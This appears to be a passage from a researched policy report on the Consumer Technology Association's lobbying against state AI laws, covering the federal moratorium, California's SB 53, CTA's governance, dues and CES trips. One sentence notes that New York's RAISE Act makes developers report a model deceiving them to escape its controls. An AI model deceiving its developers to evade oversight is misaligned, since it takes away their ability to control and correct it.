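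The evidence is weaker for California's SB 1047, the frontier safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. In a coalition letter, CalChamber (2024) argued that the federal government should handle the issue and that the bill would add confusion. CTA told Newsom in August 2025 that it had "strongly supported" his veto, but this does not show that it joined the coalition or lobbied against the bill beforehand.

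CTA's opposition to the successor bill, SB 53, is much better documented. In the same August letter, CTA asked Newsom to veto SB 53 along with SB 7, AB 1018 and two other AI bills. CalMatters' *Consumer Technology Association* also lists CTA as "Against" SB 53, SB 7 and AB 1018. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's summary of SB 53's opponents names several other trade groups but omits CTA.

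In its letter, CTA objected that SB 7 and AB 1018 would burden small businesses, but it did not make that objection to SB 53. It objected instead to audits, to the timing of transparency reports and to states regulating models at all. Leaving out small businesses made sense, since SB 53 would apply mainly to "a small handful of very powerful companies", according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. One of those companies, the AI developer Anthropic, supported the bill. California enacted SB 53 that year, and New York later adopted its $500 million revenue threshold.

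### What general law would still cover

Like CTA, other groups argued that states could still police deception, discrimination and safety risks through technology-neutral law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) described the moratorium as a pause on "AI-specific regulations", and in January 2026 R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) said that existing laws would continue to apply.

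The moratorium contained an exemption along these lines. Under the House text, a state could enforce a requirement on AI if the requirement came from a generally applicable law that treated other systems with "comparable functions" the same way.

If a retailer's chatbot falsely told customers that a warranty covers water damage, the state could still sue, on CTA's reading. A general consumer fraud statute forbids misleading customers, whether the false claim comes from a chatbot, a website or a salesperson. CTA could also point to California's attorney general, who has issued guidance on how existing state law applies to AI in health care.

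A chatbot can give accurate answers and still leave customers thinking they are talking to a person. Utah passed a law in 2024 that requires businesses to disclose in certain circumstances that a customer is dealing with generative AI. The rule has to single out AI because customers don't mistake other sources of information, such as printed leaflets, for people. Haykel judged that the moratorium would "likely" void Utah's law. The state could use its fraud statute instead, but it would probably have to show that the company's silence had misled customers about something that mattered to them. A disclosure law avoids that argument because it sets out in advance what companies must do.

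Some opponents thought even the fraud statute was at risk. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity* argues that the exemption saved "nothing". The exemption compared AI with other "models and systems", but AI often replaces a person, and the bill defined AI so broadly that hardly any comparable software would fall outside the definition. The drafting was poor enough to invite lawsuits on this point. But a court would probably hesitate to conclude that Congress wrote a meaningless exemption, and Haykel, who also opposed the moratorium, read the exemption as preserving general laws. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2025) claimed more cautiously that the moratorium "could also frustrate" enforcement of those laws.

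Even if CTA's reading is correct, general laws are hard to enforce when nobody knows that a company used AI or how the system worked. An applicant whom a screening tool rejects because of her race can sue under ordinary discrimination law, but first she has to suspect the tool. Illinois's notice requirement would help her do that, and Haykel lists the Illinois law among those the moratorium would likely void. More than 100 organizations warned in a joint letter, the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), that without transparency rules, regulators might be unable to enforce even tort or antidiscrimination law.

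A bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general, who would have had to rely on general law, also thought it was not enough. In a passage Winters quotes, they told Congress that halting state action "while Congress fails to act in this area is irresponsible". They overstated the harm when they said the bill would leave Americans "entirely unprotected", since federal law and at least some general state law would have remained. But attorneys general bring many of the fraud and consumer protection cases that CTA was counting on, so their view of what those laws can do deserves weight. The quoted passages criticize the bill and do not mention CTA.

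### What the safety groups objected to

Encode, ARI and the Transparency Coalition signed the joint letter, which does not name CTA. The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the social harms of technology, did not sign it.

Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, emphasized harms already happening. Its statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* cited deepfake pornography and AI scams against older people, and did not name CTA. General law handles the scams fairly well, because tricking someone out of their savings is fraud with or without a cloned voice, but deepfakes are harder. The House had exempted criminal penalties, which many deepfake laws impose, from the moratorium, but the Senate's 5 June version dropped that exemption. In its 24 June letter, CTA asked senators to keep the moratorium and did not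 ask them to restore the exemption.

ARI objected mainly to the moratorium's breadth. Haykel criticizes the text of the bills rather than CTA, and finds that they might reach beyond AI laws to rules on privacy and social media. For example, the paper rates Texas's general privacy law as "possibly" at risk because it lets people opt out of automated profiling. If Haykel is right, a state that followed CTA's advice to regulate in technology-neutral ways could still have had its laws blocked.

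As a signatory of the joint letter, the Transparency Coalition focused its objection on access to information about how AI systems work. Such access matters most for the safety risks on CTA's list. The RAISE Act requires a frontier developer to report when a model deceives it to escape its controls in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. It is hard to see how a state could write that rule without singling out AI. General liability law might let victims sue after a disaster, but it would not require the developer to warn the state beforehand.

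## Is the association a front for large technology companies?

People who accuse a trade group of fronting for "Big Tech" can mean different things. They may mean that it conceals who funds it or poses as something other than an industry lobby, which is the usual sense of "front group". They may mean that a few large members control an association that openly belongs to the industry. Or they may accept that the association hides nothing and that no members dictate to it, but object that its name and its many small members mislead lawmakers about whom it represents.

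Evidence for one of these charges may not support another. A critic could establish concealment by finding an undisclosed sponsor. To establish control, the critic would need minutes, emails or votes showing that large members set CTA's position on a bill. To establish misrepresentation, the critic would need a bill on which large and small firms had opposing interests and CTA took the large firms' side while claiming to speak for the small ones.

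### Does CTA hide whom it works for?

*Front groups*, an entry in the online lobbying encyclopedia SourceWatch, defines a front group as a group that claims to represent one agenda while serving another interest "whose sponsorship is hidden or rarely mentioned". CTA doesn't fit that definition well. It publishes the names of its directors and their employers, and U.S. Senate lobbying records describe it as a "trade organization representing consumer technology companies".

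CTA is just as open about its goals for AI. On its AI Working Group page, it promises to educate policymakers so that no law will "delay, restrict or ban" AI development. A group posing as a neutral voice would be unlikely to publish that goal.

No critic appears to have publicly called CTA a front group. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the largest technology companies, has come closest. *Amazon*, its dossier on that company's lobbying, says many of the groups Amazon funds back the company's policies "while appearing to maintain independence", and gives CTA as an example. Its evidence about CTA is that Amazon paid the association at least $10,000 in 2022 and that both opposed the same antitrust bill. But Amazon is an acknowledged member, and by the rates in Strata-gee's *Trade Group Says It Delivers ‘Expanded Services’*, a company of its size would have owed between $10,000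 and $40,000 in ordinary dues that year, depending on its membership category.

The same dossier describes a much better example of concealment. Google and Amazon were the only funders of the Connected Commerce Council in 2022. The council wrote letters to regulators, then got small business owners to sign and send them without telling the owners where its money came from.

*The Tech Industry Playbook To Pass Weak, Ineffectual State ‘Privacy’ Laws*, by the civil rights group Color of Change, calls the State Privacy and Security Coalition, a privacy lobby, "an industry front group." It accuses the coalition of organizing Vermont business associations, including one for ski areas, to oppose privacy bills. The paper does not mention CTA.

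Like the Connected Commerce Council's letters, CTA's May 2025 letter to Speaker Johnson carried small-business signatures in support of something the largest companies wanted. But Skip West, Jennifer Bernards and Ximena Gates signed it as leaders of CTA's Entrepreneur Council, and CTA named itself in the first sentence, so Johnson's staff could see that the signers were connected to the association.

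The signatures of West, president of MAXSA Innovations, and Gates, founder of BuildWithin, are good evidence that some small-business leaders inside CTA supported the moratorium. They are weaker evidence of what the other small members thought, because the letter cites no vote or survey of them.

### Who governs CTA?

CTA has two boards, and only the Executive Board governs. The Consumer Technology Association's *CTA Announces 2026 Executive Board and Board of Industry Leaders* (2025) names 13 directors from outside its staff. Nine work for publicly traded companies or their subsidiaries: Amazon, AMD, Best Buy, Brunswick, GitLab, Panasonic, Resmed, Samsung and Sony. Three come from much smaller firms, and CTA listed the other without a company.

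Large companies therefore hold most of the seats, but most of these companies are not the ones critics usually have in mind. Of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, only Amazon has a seat on the governing board. Google, Meta and Microsoft have employees on the Board of Industry Leaders, which advises on policy and events. West and Gates sit on that board too, and Gates was on the governing board in 2023.

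The best support for the charge that large technology companies control the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) is its choice of chair. The association's *CTA Announces 2025 Executive Board and Board of Industry Leaders* (2024) names Steve Downer, an Amazon vice president, as chair for 2025, the year CTA sent both of its moratorium letters. But CTA had already asked Congress for rules that would preempt state laws in April 2024, before Downer's term began, and the chair in 2023 was Carmichael Roberts, who co-founded a small company, Oxipital AI. No public evidence shows that Downer or Amazon directed CTA's position on state AI laws.

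Small members have a little formal power. According to a copy of CTA's 2023 tax filing published by Civic Intelligence, a nominating committee draws up a slate of directors, and regular members vote for or against the whole slate, so they can't choose between candidates. If each company has one vote, the small firms could in principle block a board they disliked. CTA also told the Internal Revenue Service that it does not make its governing documents public, so outsiders can't check how it weights votes or who picks the nominating committee.

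Members have no contractual right to decide what CTA lobbies for. The association's *Membership Terms and Conditions* allow it to choose which policy issues to take up and to restrict its advocacy on any subject at its "sole discretion". At least on paper, the same terms apply to Amazon and a ten-person startup.

### Dues, CES and influence

Dues depend on a company's North American revenue. Under the 2023 rates that Strata-gee published, a core member with less than $1 million in revenue paid $500 a year, while one with $100 billion or more paid $100,000, or 200 times as much.

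Larger companies probably pay most of CTA's dues, although they make up only about 20 percent of its members. This is a rough estimate, because CTA does not publish dues totals by company size. It has about 1,200 members and counts 80 percent of them, or 960, as small. If each small member paid $1,500, the 2023 rate for companies with revenue of $2 million to $5 million, together they would pay $1.44 million. The other 240 members would match that if they paid $6,000 each, and the 2023 rate for companies with more than $30 million in revenue was at least $9,000 before discounts.

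Some small members resented the 2023 rates. Under the old rules, startups could join for $95. One reader told Strata-gee that his dues had gone from $350 to $1,900 and that he was leaving. Gary Yacoubian, who runs the speaker maker SVS and has held several posts at CTA, replied that his dues had been "comically low" for what he got, which included CTA's work on tariffs and breakfast with the heads of much larger companies. The largest companies' dues also rose, from $40,000 to $100,000.

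But dues make up less than half of CTA's revenue. It took in $115.4 million in 2023, according to ProPublica's database of nonprofit tax filings, and 89.4 percent of that came from "program services". The filing data do not separate CES from dues, but when CTA held CES online in 2021 because of the pandemic, its program revenue fell to $18.3 million, from $127.4 million in 2020. Dues cannot have exceeded $18.3 million that year, so the rest of CTA's usual program revenue must come mostly from the show in Las Vegas.

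A $100,000 payment from Amazon would be less than 0.1% of CTA's 2023 revenue, and CTA could survive losing it, which weakens one version of the claim that large companies control the association. CTA's total revenue had risen to $153.8 million by 2024. Large companies may matter far more as exhibitors and sponsors, since companies pay for CES space by the square foot. CTA doesn't publish CES income by exhibitor, so outsiders can't tell how much more.

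### What the lobbying figures cover

CTA reported spending $4.98 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $3.92 million in 2023, according to OpenSecrets, which tracks money in US politics. These are substantial sums for a trade association, but Amazon alone spent more than $21 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to the Tech Oversight Project. OpenSecrets also counts 24 of CTA's 32 registered lobbyists in 2024 as former government employees.

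The $4.98 million includes spending on issues other than AI. In the 2023–2024 Congress, the bill that appeared most often in CTA's lobbying reports would have required carmakers to keep AM radio in every vehicle. The 2024 federal privacy bill was also among the bills listed most often.

Government Technology reported in 2024 that CTA had spent about $269,000 "lobbying the issue" at the Connecticut capitol since 2021, citing the Office of State Ethics. In context, "the issue" seems to be AI. But Maroney introduced the AI bill in 2024, so a total that starts in 2021 probably includes CTA's lobbying on other subjects. CTA lobbies on other subjects elsewhere. In Wisconsin's lobbying register, it lists its interests as the design, manufacture, packaging, sale, recycling and regulation of electronic devices. The $269,000 is better read as an upper limit on what CTA had spent against Connecticut's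 AI bill than as an estimate of it.

### Trips to Las Vegas

CTA also pays for congressional staff to attend CES. Capital News Service's *Tech lobby uses glitzy electronics show to woo key House policymakers* (2024) examined these trips. Reporters at the University of Maryland's Howard Center for Investigative Journalism used House travel disclosures to build a database of about 17,000 privately sponsored trips by House members and staff, and compared it with tax records and lobbying registrations. They left out the Senate because its disclosure forms are harder to analyze.

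According to data on House travel, CTA paid for staff to attend CES about 400 times between 2012 and 2023, and for representatives about 34 times. CES was the most common technology-related destination in the data. In 2023, CTA spent almost $90,000 on at least 45 House travelers, or roughly $2,000 each.

In 2024 CTA sponsored at least 42 House staffers, 21 of whom worked for the Energy and Commerce Committee or one of its members. The committee handles technology bills, and its staff published the moratorium in May 2025. The reporters did not give the committee's share for earlier years.

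The trips appear to be legal. After the lobbyist Jack Abramoff's conviction in 2006, Congress restricted travel paid for by organizations that lobby but left an exception for one day of work-related events with up to two nights' lodging. Roll Call's *Aides Take Advantage of Rules to Extend Trips* (2013) reported that several staffers combined this exception with a rule on personal travel to stay in Las Vegas for three nights.

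CTA has defended the trips in much the same way for over a decade. Petricone (2013) responded to Roll Call on CTA's behalf in *Expo Provides Lawmakers With a Valuable Look at New Technology*, writing that CTA's policy sessions let staff talk to "everyone from startup founders to public-interest advocates". Shapiro told the Howard Center in a written statement that the travel law was "extremely restrictive" and kept lawmakers from learning about new technology. CTA declined an interview.

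Former staffers were more candid about the panels. One Republican who had attended several times said CTA gets to "put the people on the panels that your membership wants" and that nobody should expect balance. The reporters contacted more than 75 former staffers, and only six agreed to talk, all anonymously. Some of the six asked why meeting lobbyists at CES should matter more than meeting them in Washington.

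Jay Obernolte, whom CTA paid for to attend in 2022, has since become central to AI policy. At a CTA event in April 2024, one of the association's directors told him, "We're really excited about all your work on AI." He later co-wrote the 2026 draft that would preempt some state AI laws. The trip probably doesn't explain his role in the draft, since he was already interested in AI and the draft is narrower than what CTA has asked for.

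Other trade groups do the same. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reports that the ITI Institute, an arm of another technology association, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin in May 2026 to meet executives from Google, Nvidia and Dell. Obernolte and Trahan released their 269-page draft four days after the aides returned, which was almost certainly too little time to write it.

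CTA also offered House members a trip to CES in January 2026, according to a CTA disclosure form. The trips give CTA's members access to the people who draft technology bills, access that most citizens and many state legislators lack. The trips aren't evidence that large members control this access. Speakers at CES in 2024 included one from Microsoft and an executive from Perceive, a much smaller company.

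### One company, several trade groups

A large company that belongs to enough trade associations doesn't need to control any one of them. Pluribus News' *How Big Tech leverages its influence in statehouses* counted at least a dozen technology trade groups that lobby state governments, many with overlapping members, and described them as "a force multiplier" for companies that often also have their own lobbyists. The article does not name CTA, but Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta are all members of CTA, CCIA and TechNet.

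A state legislator who receives letters against an AI bill from all three groups might think that three parts of the industry had separately studied the bill and disliked it, when the same four companies help pay for every letter. None of the groups would have concealed anything. Maggie O'Neil, a Maine representative whose privacy bill failed, said she very rarely heard from the companies directly and instead heard from "organizations that lobbied on their behalf", according to Pluribus.

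The groups describe the arrangement differently. Schruers of CCIA compared it to "zone defense", with enough work for everyone, and TechNet's David Edmonson said each group has its own priorities. NetChoice and Chamber of Progress say their member companies do not vote on the positions they take. Lynette Spillman, a sociologist who has written a book on trade associations, doubted that such associations do much for their members' profits. She thought big corporations join many of them as "a sort of insurance policy".

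One example is California's AB 1018, which CTA opposed. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, a nonprofit that supported the bill, told the Dutch research group SOMO that perhaps a hundred people were lobbying in the Capitol rotunda in the last days of the 2025 session, and that half were there to kill that one bill. SOMO's *The United States* names TechNet, the Business Software Alliance and the California Chamber of Commerce among the bill's opponents, but not CTA. The Chamber also spoke for insurers and banks that use automated decisions, so the opposition's apparent breadth was partly real.

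CTA also adds to the number of voices by funding policy groups. Its 2023 grants included $25,000 to Americans for Tax Reform, $15,000 to the Competitive Enterprise Institute and $10,000 to the foundation of Engine, which lobbies for startups. It also gave $40,000 to the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group. These grants are too small to buy a position, but a legislator who hears from both CTA and Engine might want to know about them.

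### The small-firm majority

CTA responds that 80 percent of its members are small businesses, and that only the largest companies can afford to comply with 50 sets of state rules. The word "consumer" in its name describes the products its members sell. Some people may take it to mean that CTA is a consumer group, but there is no sign that any legislator has been misled by it.

The 80 percent figure is hard to check, partly because CTA's letter does not define a small business. The figure has also barely changed while CTA's membership has shrunk. ATSC (2017), a television standards body that CTA helped found, reported that CTA had more than 2,200 member companies, 80 percent of them startups and small businesses. By February 2025, CTA claimed just over 1,200 members. If both percentages are right, CTA had about 800 fewer small members in 2025 than in 2017.

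Even the exact share of members that are small firms would be a poor measure of their influence. Small firms can be four-fifths of the members and still pay a minority of the dues and hold a minority of the board seats, as they appear to at CTA. But a policy that Amazon wants can also help a startup, as a single national law replacing several state laws might.

Bills that apply only to the largest companies are a better test of whether CTA is a front for them. In 2022 Congress was considering the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would have stopped giant platforms from favoring their own products over those of rivals, many of them small. CTA opposed the bill and said it would "cause irreparable harm to small businesses and startups", according to the Tech Oversight Project. Some small sellers did depend on services such as Amazon Prime and may have agreed. But the bill regulated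 only giants, and at least some of CTA's small members stood to gain from it.

CTA's opposition to California's SB 53 fits the same pattern, except that CTA did not claim to be protecting small businesses in that case. Its opposition to the two bills supports the misrepresentation charge more than anything in its moratorium letters does, where the interests of large and small firms at least partly coincided.
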